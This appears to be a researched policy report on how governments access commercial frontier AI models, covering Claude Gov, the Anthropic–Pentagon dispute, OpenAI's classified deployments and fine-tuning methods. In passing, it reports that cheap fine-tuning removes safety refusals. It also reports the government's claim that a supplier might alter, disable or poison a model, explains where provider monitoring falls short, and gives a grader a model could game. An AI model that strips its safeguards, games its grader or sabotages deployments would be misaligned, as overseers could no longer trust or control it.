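# Government access to commercial frontier AI models, and whether it can replace building one

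## What access a government can have, and what training-adjacent work means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, train these models and sell access to them. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Governments buy access much as firms do, through ordinary accounts and cloud contracts. A few governments also have arrangements unavailable to ordinary firms, such as versions altered for intelligence work, copies on classified computers, or a look at a model before its release. Building a comparable model from scratch costs far more than buying access, and most states could not do it, so many of them face the practical question of whether access is an adequate substitute.

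### Three claims

The case for relying on access includes three claims that are easy to confuse, though each can be true even if the next is false. The first is that states have access to commercial frontier models. The second is that this access permits training-adjacent work, which means adapting a model or helping to produce one without pre-training it from scratch. The third and strongest is that a state with such access does not need a model of its own.

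Nobody seems to have published all three as a single argument, though parts of it are in print. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments choosing a large language model, cites OpenAI's contracts with the US Department of Defense and the Australian government. It adds that such contracts are often secret and that more probably exist than are publicly known. But access has limits. ORF Middle East reports that in May 2026 a Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, told parliament that his government had no direct access to Mythos, an Anthropic model on restricted release.

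Chatham House, the London think tank, comes closest to addressing training-adjacent work. It suggests that middle powers explore partnerships with frontier developers and look into distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. It does not say whether a developer's terms would allow a customer to distill its models. The policy writer Leicht, in *Cut Off*, thinks distillation could push developers to restrict access because it threatens the revenue from their models.

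Other writers also argue that access makes a national model unnecessary, most with qualifications. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* recommends that Australia press for priority access to American models, because it is unlikely to catch up with American firms. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, wants middle powers to import the best models from several suppliers and keep weaker models of their own. A column in The Korea Times (2026) argues that a government able to switch between several frontier models has little to fear from losing access to one, but does not consider such diversification enough for sovereignty.

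By contrast, *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that states without frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, take a middle position. They argue that states can control how and where a model runs, but only a handful can train models at the leaders' pace.

Much of the writing against building a frontier model focuses on cost. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, for instance, says that most states will never be able to build or sustain frontier infrastructure alone. That is probably right, but it does not show that access can replace building a model, because a state may need its own model even if it cannot build one.

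### How a model is built

Pre-training comes first and usually costs the most. The developer starts with random weights (the numbers that make up the model), has the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection, and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Meta used more than 15 trillion such fragments, or tokens, for its Llama 3 models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million processor-hours for its V3 model, at a cost of about $5.6 million, although Lu and colleagues warn that published figures often cover only the final run. Hardware also fails at this scale. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of pre-training its largest Llama 3 model. These are older models, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Pre-training is finished before a commercial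 model goes on sale, so customers have no part in it.

In fine-tuning, the developer trains the finished base model further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text, and refuses some requests. A customer can take part without holding the weights if the provider sells fine-tuning as a service. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a service in which the customer supplies prompts with correct responses and can then use the customised model.

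Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example answers. The model attempts a task, a grader marks the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An outside customer can contribute to this stage too. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer writes the grader and OpenAI's training algorithm changes the weights. This stage can be much cheaper than pre-training. The Chinese developer MiniMax said the reinforcement learning for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 processors and cost about $530,000, roughly a tenth of the cost DeepSeek gave for V3.

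Developers test the model throughout this process and after it. They measure it on sets of questions and tasks, and employ people to provoke harmful answers. An outsider can do much of this with an ordinary account, by sending questions and marking the answers. Writing the questions may be the harder part. AI Singapore, the state-backed programme behind the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages, found no good test sets for Lao or Khmer and had to make new ones. An ordinary account does not let an outsider examine the model's internal workings or test it with the provider's filters switched off.

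### Where use ends and training-adjacent work begins

A ministry that asks a model to summarise a document is using the model without changing its weights. The same is true of a ministry that connects a model to its archive, so that software finds relevant files and adds them to each question, although this can look like a custom model. SkillsFuture Singapore, a public training agency, analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter with this kind of retrieval.

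Work is training-adjacent when it produces a changed model or material for making one. This includes fine-tuning, as well as asking a commercial model to write training examples, grade another model's answers, or program the software that runs a training job. A provider that sees only the requests may not be able to distinguish this work from ordinary use. For example, the same request for a thousand summaries of news reports is ordinary use if analysts read the summaries, but training-adjacent if an engineer trains a second model on them.

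The line between pre-training and training-adjacent work is less clear for continued pre-training, in which someone trains a finished model on a large new body of text. AI Singapore did this with 200 billion tokens for a 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION model based on Meta's Llama. According to figures collected by Lu and colleagues, the whole adaptation took about 76,000 processor-hours, a little over one per cent of the roughly 6.4 million needed to pre-train a Llama model of that size. Continued pre-training counts here as training-adjacent because it starts from somebody else's finished weights. It also requires access to those weights, which AI Singapore had because Meta publishes them.

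### Six kinds of access

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, trace the idea of classifying access to AI back to Solaiman's gradient of release, which runs from fully closed to fully open, and Shevlane's "structured access", in which a developer offers a model through an interface that it can monitor and shut off. Lu and colleagues arrange a government's options from buying to building. The six kinds of access below are sorted by what the government can alter, who is watching, and who can stop it. Contracts for the middle rows are mostly secret, so those entries describe what the technical set-up makes possible, and a particular contract may differ.

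| Kind of access | What the customer can change | What the provider can see | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API (the customer's software sends requests to the provider's computers) | Instructions, attached documents and surrounding software | Requests and answers, subject to the contract | The provider, or its home government by order |
| Fine-tuning through an API | The weights of a private variant, indirectly, through examples or a grader | The same, plus the training material | The same; the variant also ends when the provider retires the base model |
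| Custom version | Nothing directly; the customer asks and the provider trains | Depends on where the model runs | The provider or its home government; on an isolated network, perhaps only future versions |
| Copy in a government data centre | Settings and surrounding software; the weights only if the licence and file format allow it | On an isolated network, only what the government passes back | The government at once; the provider can withhold support and new versions |
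| Pre-release testing with safeguards off | Which filters apply, by agreement; not the weights | Usually the requests, if the model stays on its computers | The provider, unless a law compels access |
| Possession of weights | Everything, including the safeguards | Nothing | Nobody but the holder, for that copy |

A hypothetical ministry has analysts who turn intercepted messages and agents' reports into short written assessments. The ministry wants a model that drafts these in the house format, gives a confidence level for each judgement, and does not refuse when the source material describes a bomb.

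With an ordinary API account, the ministry can start the same afternoon. It can put its house rules and a few good examples in the prompt and get usable drafts of anything unclassified. It can't include intercepts, because every request leaves the government's network. A government cloud eases that problem without changing the model. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced two standard Claude 3 models in an Amazon cloud for US government work and in Amazon's marketplace for the American intelligence agencies. The model still refuses some requests, and the provider still decides when to retire it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page promises at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model, but previews may be retired with two weeks' notice, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. The version of GPT-5 dated August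 2025 leaves the API in December 2026. An order from the provider's home government can end access even sooner. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from a US order of June 2026 that officials can have a commercial model withdrawn at any time, without notice and usually without any remedy in the contract.

Suppose the drafts are decent but the confidence levels are erratic. Fine-tuning through an API might fix that, but the ministry would have to give the provider past assessments. It would assemble, say, two thousand of them with their source material, or write a program that marks each draft, and the provider would train a private variant.

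In October 2026, a government may struggle to buy fine-tuning for the newest closed models. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from existing ones after 6 January 2027. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. AWS's *Anthropic* page lists models for ordinary use up to Claude Opus 5.5. A government may still be able to negotiate fine-tuning that isn't offered publicly.

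With a custom version, the developer does the work. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models that the company built from agencies' feedback and offers only to users in classified environments. Our ministry would explain that its analysts need to discuss bombs, and the developer would train a version that refuses less. The ministry would get the behaviour it wants but learn little about how to produce it. It would also have to be eligible, and Claude Gov is only for American customers. Other governments have less restrictive options, such as OpenAI for Countries, which allows local deployment and customisation, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026). The same article warns that such products change the form of a country's dependence on American suppliers but don't remove it.

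If the intercepts are too secret for any outside computer, the model has to be installed on the ministry's own. *Classified frontier* (2026), a repost on a personal blog, describes couriers carrying the weights of OpenAI's o3 in cases to Venado, an American supercomputer on a classified network with no connection to the internet. One repost is thin evidence for the details, but a model can reach a network with no outside connection only if someone carries it in. With such a copy, the ministry could feed in the intercepts, and no one at the company could see them or switch the model off. The ministry might still be unable to retrain the model on them, because the developer might supply sealed files or a licence that forbids changes. Foreign governments may find such copies hard to get, since Leicht notes that weights in a poorly secured data centre are a target for theft and that many countries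 have not begun to think about securing their data centres.

Pre-release testing with safeguards off would be of little direct use to the ministry's analysts. It serves a different office, usually a state testing institute that wants to know the worst a model can do. Testing with safeguards off can also be done after a model's release. When the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026, they also ran leading closed American models for comparison and disabled those models' system-level safeguards, as Woodward and Rogoyski record.

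The access these testers get varies because there is no common standard. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" without defining it, and that a US executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary government preview based on a classified threshold. The ministry might learn from colleagues who test models that the next model handles its language better, but it would still have to buy that model.

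The remaining kind of access is possession of the weights. The simple, lawful way to get them is to download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Lu and colleagues also list a licensed route, in which a government buys a proprietary base model and carries out the later training on its own premises, but this is the only hybrid route for which they give no example. Once it has the weights, the ministry can do everything it has wanted so far, including training the model on the intercepts themselves and removing its refusals. Removing refusals is cheap. Toh and Jain cite work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing. The developer can no longer monitor, patch or revoke the ministry's copy.

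Using a downloadable model means giving up some capability, because the best closed models are not available to download. In the July assessment, Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe outcome in any of 41 tasks that involved attacking real software flaws, while the most capable closed models reached it in about twenty on average. The ministry may never notice this gap, because drafting reports is less demanding than writing exploits.

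Weights also reveal less than one might expect about how a model was made. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal post, Banerjee thinks a thief would learn the model's architecture and not much else about the developer's methods. The same should be true of a lawful owner. The ministry can keep adapting its copy for years, but it depends on the next release for a better base model, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could restrict future Chinese models just as Washington has restricted American ones.

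## Custom models for US defence and intelligence agencies

Since 2025, American agencies have had something close to what the hypothetical ministry wanted, a model that would read secret documents and refuse less. An unusual amount of information about the arrangement is public, mostly because Anthropic, which supplies the model, sued the Pentagon, and both sides had to file evidence about how it works.

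### Claude Gov

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes only for national security customers. The department got the models through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025.

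The Gov models refuse less than public Claude when a user gives them classified material. Anthropic also claims that they are better with intelligence and defence documents, with languages and dialects that matter to the agencies, and with cybersecurity data, but its announcement has no figures for any of this. The reduction in refusals probably matters most in practice. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

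Claude Gov also differs from commercial Claude in the software around the model. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything.

Anthropic says that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. The results could still differ, since a model that refuses less should score differently on a test of refusals. The announcement doesn't include any scores. Before a new Claude model goes into use on Pentagon systems, the department and the cloud companies also check its security, give it realistic prompts, and compare its answers with baselines and human answers. Anthropic doesn't supervise these tests and only responds to feedback and requests.

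Which version of Claude an official may use depends on how sensitive the material is. Claude for Government, an app for federal, state and local agencies, is easily confused with Claude Gov, which is separate. The table below is based on Anthropic's *Claude for government*. FedRAMP High is the strictest level of the federal scheme for authorising cloud services that hold unclassified data, and Impact Level 5 (IL5) is a Pentagon standard for controlled unclassified data. Amazon and Google rent out models through Bedrock and Vertex AI, respectively.

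| Product | FedRAMP High | IL5 | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Government | Yes | No | In pilot |
| Claude Enterprise (the product for firms) | No | No | No |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gov models in Amazon Bedrock | No | No | Yes |
| Claude on Google Cloud Vertex AI | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic also says that "Claude" is available through Bedrock in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret regions. "Claude" here probably means the Gov models. If it doesn't, the statement contradicts the third row.

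### ChatGPT Gov and GenAI.mil

ChatGPT Gov is much closer to an ordinary commercial product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), an agency runs the service in its own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which makes it easier to meet government security rules. At launch it used GPT-4o, the same model other customers had. Staff can build "custom GPTs", which add instructions and files to the existing model without changing its weights. OpenAI's usual usage policies apply. In January 2025 the company was still considering whether to extend the service to Microsoft's classified regions.

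GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff access to AI models from several companies. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon said later that month that it would add Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI had received a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each received one of the same size in July. A lawsuit has put the terms of Anthropic's agreement on record, but none has done so for Google's or xAI's. Those two agreements presumably permit any lawful use, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials in January 2026 to put that clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

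### How a usage policy binds a government

A usage policy lists things that customers agree not to do with a model, and it binds a government like any other contract term. The Pentagon used Claude through other companies' platforms. Those companies agreed to the policy, which also covered the Pentagon's use.

Anthropic has relaxed its policy for agencies in stages. When its Claude 3 models were current, Anthropic wrote exceptions that let a few agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as finding covert influence campaigns or warning of military activity. It kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version of the policy also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and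 lethal autonomous warfare.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude, so the Pentagon could have broken the policy without Anthropic noticing, as long as the model didn't refuse.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

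The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it seems to. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply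 held values. Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting on 4 December to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If that is accurate, the Pentagon's objection is understandable. The judge, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more broadly that a vendor able to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. This argument is stronger than the sabotage argument the government first made in court.

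On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. He said that otherwise the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied both that Claude was a danger to national security and that it was essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours or days. The Pentagon, which used it more heavily, got six months to phase it out. On 4 March Anthropic received the formal designation, and that morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

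Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the department had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company in March and again, after a fuller review, on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government had changed its account of the danger during the case. On 17 March Michael said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or switch it off before or during a military operation. A week later he no longer claimed this, and the government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same and that the department had no reason to suspect Anthropic.

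The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. It refused in April to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains why the two results are compatible. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might interfere with a system. In a passage quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Washington judges wrote that the definition hinges "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority thought that Anthropic's training methods could constrain the department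 even if the company never touched Claude after delivery.

The majority is right that refusals learned in training stay with a model installed on an isolated network. But the restrictions that caused the dispute were in a contract. The majority's reasoning also applies to every other large commercial developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests.

Both rulings stand for now. Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the other designation as still in force. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, while other federal agencies may use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges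 DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

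The government remained interested in Anthropic's models throughout this period. Lin cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos.

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act may be the most instructive part of the dispute for other governments. The United States could at least threaten to compel an American company to keep supplying it on the government's terms, whereas a foreign government in the same position would have only its contract and diplomatic pressure.

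### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract, which lets the department use the models "for all lawful purposes". Anthropic had refused to give much the same permission without its two exceptions. OpenAI nevertheless says that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

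The contract wording gives only moderate support to that claim. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so it does not rule out this use where none of them does. OpenAI says the contract requires use to comply with the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, even if they later change. The quoted text gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but it cites the surveillance laws by name without specifying which version applies.

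OpenAI relies more on its technical arrangements. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones. OpenAI runs the filters around the models and can update them, and its engineers with security clearances help the government. It says it will not supply models without safety training and could end the contract if the department violates the terms.

OpenAI thus keeps more technical control over a live Pentagon system than Anthropic ever had. If the Pentagon were worried mainly about a supplier interfering during an operation, it should have found OpenAI's arrangement riskier. It still accepted OpenAI's terms, which fits the D.C. Circuit's finding that Anthropic's refusal of the lawful-use clause prompted the designation.

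On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording. Under one new clause, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Another extends this to deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sources, which matters because agencies can buy data such as location records without a warrant. Because of the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", the clauses may not cover information about Americans that an agency collects while pursuing somebody else.

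OpenAI also reported that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service, and that supplying them would require a new agreement. Neither of the two clauses that OpenAI quotes contains this assurance. It may be in an unpublished part of the contract or may be only a statement by the department. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled messaging that week had only raised more questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding. Even taken at face value, the assurance rules out NSA access only until the two sides sign a new agreement.

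### What a provider can see on a classified network

According to a declaration that Anthropic submitted, the company cannot access, change or shut down Claude Gov once the model is in place. It also cannot see the department's prompts or the risk scores that the monitor records. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that it could not interfere, but the government did not rebut the declaration, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the company's lack of access as undisputed.

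A provider may still learn from people how its model is being used. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, so the executive probably learned about the operation from the vendor or another partner. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

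OpenAI claims to see more. It says its set-up lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits, partly by running and updating classifiers, which are programs that flag suspect requests or answers. Some results would presumably have to reach OpenAI's staff, most likely the cleared ones working inside the classified environment. OpenAI hasn't published whether they see whole conversations or only warnings, or whether any records leave the network. The cloud companies and contractors operate the computers and may well see more than the developer does, but how much they can see isn't public either.

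### Whether an agency can fine-tune the model itself

None of the published terms gives an agency the right to fine-tune a model. Agencies receive Claude Gov as a finished model, which stays the same until Anthropic trains a replacement. ChatGPT Gov offers custom GPTs, which don't change the model's weights. OpenAI's published account of its classified agreement has no provision for fine-tuning. OpenAI also promises not to supply models without safety training, and that promise would be hard to keep if the Pentagon could fine-tune them, because fine-tuning can remove refusals cheaply.

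The full contracts are not public, so an unpublished clause could allow fine-tuning. Anthropic's $200 million agreement was meant to "integrate and optimize" AI across the Defense Department. That wording is vague enough to include fine-tuning, but nothing shows that the agreement did.

The court case offers some indirect evidence that the Pentagon could not retrain Claude itself. The government feared limits that Anthropic had trained into Claude. If the Pentagon could have retrained the model, it might have removed some of those limits, which would have been an obvious alternative to banning the company. The law required the Pentagon to consider less drastic measures, and Lin found no discussion of any in its records. However, officials who hurried through the process could have overlooked retraining.

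An agency can use Claude Gov to help train its own smaller model without access to Claude's weights. For example, Claude Gov could write training examples or grade the smaller model's answers. The agency's contract might forbid this, but Anthropic cannot see the prompts, so it would be unlikely to find out unless the agency or a contractor told it.

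## Training a commercial model on government data

No published contract gives an American agency the right to retrain a commercial model, but two arrangements come closer than the agency deals do. OpenAI has put a copy of one of its models on a government supercomputer at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The Pentagon has discussed letting companies train military versions of their models on classified data. No one has said publicly that the Los Alamos copy has been trained on the laboratory's secrets or that the Pentagon's training has begun.

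### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement with the US national laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) says the company would work with Microsoft to deploy "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer built with Nvidia processors. Los Alamos used the word "install" in its own announcement. The o-series were OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado was running o3 on a classified network by 28 August 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency that oversees the three laboratories, mentioned only "o-series" models in its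 announcement (NNSA, 2025).

The model's weights were almost certainly installed on Venado, although OpenAI and the laboratory don't mention weights in these announcements. The word "deploy" alone could also mean a connection to OpenAI's own computers, but the laboratory says that Venado's processors run the model, which requires the weights to be in Venado's memory.

Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that the couriers mentioned in Section 1 delivered the weights in May 2025, accompanied by armed security. The reporter, Joshua Keating, visited the laboratory in January 2026 and presumably heard this from somebody there. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes the same passage, so it confirms Keating's wording but is not a second source for the delivery.

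The laboratory lists plutonium ageing and guardrails against biological threats among Venado's uses on the classified network. Teresa Robbins, the agency's acting head at the time, spoke of using AI to analyse diagnostic data, improve experimental designs and run facilities better. Staff type questions at their desks as they would with ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on the tool.

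The uses described so far involve people consulting a finished model. There is no positive evidence that anyone has fine-tuned o3 on nuclear weapons data, although OpenAI and the laboratory might well keep quiet about it, so their silence proves little. Keating writes in Vox that the records of the more than 1,000 nuclear tests the United States carried out between 1945 and 1992 are "now training data for artificial intelligence", but doesn't say that anyone fine-tuned o3 on them. A weapons laboratory can train many other kinds of model on test records, such as a small network that approximates a slow physics simulation.

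There is better evidence that the laboratories want to train a model on their own data. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype language model that the same three laboratories trained together, using free tools from Nvidia and Meta, without pooling their documents. In each round, every laboratory trains a copy on its own data and sends out the resulting weights. Software then averages the three sets of weights and returns the result to all three laboratories. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project at Sandia, said that commercial language models often fall short on the laboratories' questions because the specialised data is inaccessible to them. Si Hammond, of the nuclear agency's computing programme, said the agency will need a lasting ability "to train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets".

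Both men work on the programme and have an interest in its continuing. But their employers are among the few organisations with a frontier developer's model on their own classified machine, and they still want one they can train. This suggests that access to a commercial model does not remove a state's need for its own, at least for nuclear weapons work.

OpenAI kept some knowledge of how Los Alamos uses the model. For the nuclear security work, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. A few OpenAI employees therefore probably know what kinds of questions the laboratories ask the model, though not necessarily the questions themselves. The published terms don't specify whether the laboratories may alter the weights. The copy is also becoming outdated, because OpenAI has released much stronger models since it released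 o3 in April 2025.

Vox reports that moving Venado to the classified network also cut off several unclassified research projects, and that this is one big reason Los Alamos is getting two new machines, Mission and Vision. Vox expected them in summer 2026. NNSA (2026) now expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028.

### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, models could process classified material but not be trained on it. The training data might include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon intended to train models on unclassified data first and see how well they performed.

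Under the reported plan, the Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would need security clearances to see it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the military versions would be separate from the companies' other models. Secrets used in training should therefore not appear in the public ChatGPT.

The summaries don't specify who would own the trained model, and owning the data doesn't settle it. A model trained on secret reports would presumably be secret too, so the company could not move it to its own systems or sell it. But the model would consist mostly of the company's commercial weights, which the Pentagon would probably hold under licence. Most likely, neither side could use the model freely without the other's consent. Because the companies would do the training, the Pentagon, like the buyer of a custom version, would learn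 little about how to do it.

Since March the Pentagon has moved ahead on deployment, which does not require training the models on government data. On 1 May it signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their models on its classified networks. It left out Anthropic, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). Oracle joined later that day. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the eight companies' products are now approved for Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and for a semi-official Level 7, though some of the contracts were still unfinished.

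The Pentagon has also asked a developer to change how its model behaves. For *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) obtained a contract document that calls for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected this wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. There seems to be no public evidence that any company has started training on classified data.

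### Looking documents up and changing weights

An official using a model may not be able to tell whether it is reading a document or relying on what it learned in training. If an analyst asks what a certain agent reported about a port last year and the model answers correctly, it may have been given the report along with the question, or it may have been trained on it.

The usual way to give a commercial model access to government documents is retrieval, which leaves its weights unchanged. Software first cuts every document in the archive into passages. A small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When an analyst asks a question, the software turns it into a list too, q, and compares q with each passage's list, d, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, q·d / (|q||d|). It then pastes the ten or so closest passages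 into the prompt, above the question, and the commercial model writes an answer.

Retrieval gives an archivist a good deal of control. If she deletes a false report, later answers won't draw on it. The software can check the analyst's clearance before it searches, and the analyst can open the passage behind any claim. Vox writes that the chatbot at Los Alamos has access to sensitive nuclear data. Either retrieval or scientists pasting files into the prompt would be enough to make that true.

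Retrieval works badly when no small set of passages contains the answer. An experienced analyst, for example, has a sense from thousands of reports of how a certain ministry words a threat it doesn't mean, but no single report states this. Even when retrieval finds the right page, the model may misread it because the page is full of unfamiliar abbreviations. Training can help with both problems, but it spreads what the model learns across a great many weights, so nobody can correct an error by deleting a passage.

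### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

The hypothetical ministry in Section 1 wanted a model to draft intelligence assessments, but the confidence levels were erratic. The ministry could try either of the two main fine-tuning methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, the ministry collects past assessments together with the source material behind them. Take one in which the correct text reads "moderate confidence". The training program gives the model the source material and the assessment up to the word before "moderate", and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Say it gives 0.6 to "high" and 0.2 to "moderate". The program measures the error as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, here −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. It then works out, for every weight w, how much the error L would change if that weight moved slightly, and it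 moves each weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The step size η is small because large steps would damage what the model already does well. The program repeats this for every token in every example, usually averaging over a batch at a time. If the model later gives "moderate" a probability of 0.5 in the same place, the error will have dropped to 0.69.

The model learns to write what the ministry's analysts wrote. If they were overconfident for twenty years, it will be too.

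Reinforcement fine-tuning can avoid this, because it needs a way to score answers but no example answers to copy. Suppose the source material concerns whether a certain army will cross a border within a month, and the ministry knows that it did. The model drafts four assessments, putting the chance of a crossing at 90, 70, 70 and 30 per cent. The ministry's grader scores each draft as one minus the square of its error, with a crossing counted as 1, giving 0.99, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.51. In one common version of the method, the program subtracts the average score, 0.83, leaving +0.16, +0.08, +0.08 and −0.32. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the drafts that scored above average more likely and the one that scored below average less likely, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

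In this one case, a more confident forecast scores higher. Over many cases, including those where the army did not attack, a model gets the best average score by giving the probability that the evidence supports. Training with this kind of grader is probably the better solution to the ministry's problem, but it depends on what the grader checks. If it only checked that each draft contained a confidence level, the model would learn to include one and might choose it at random.

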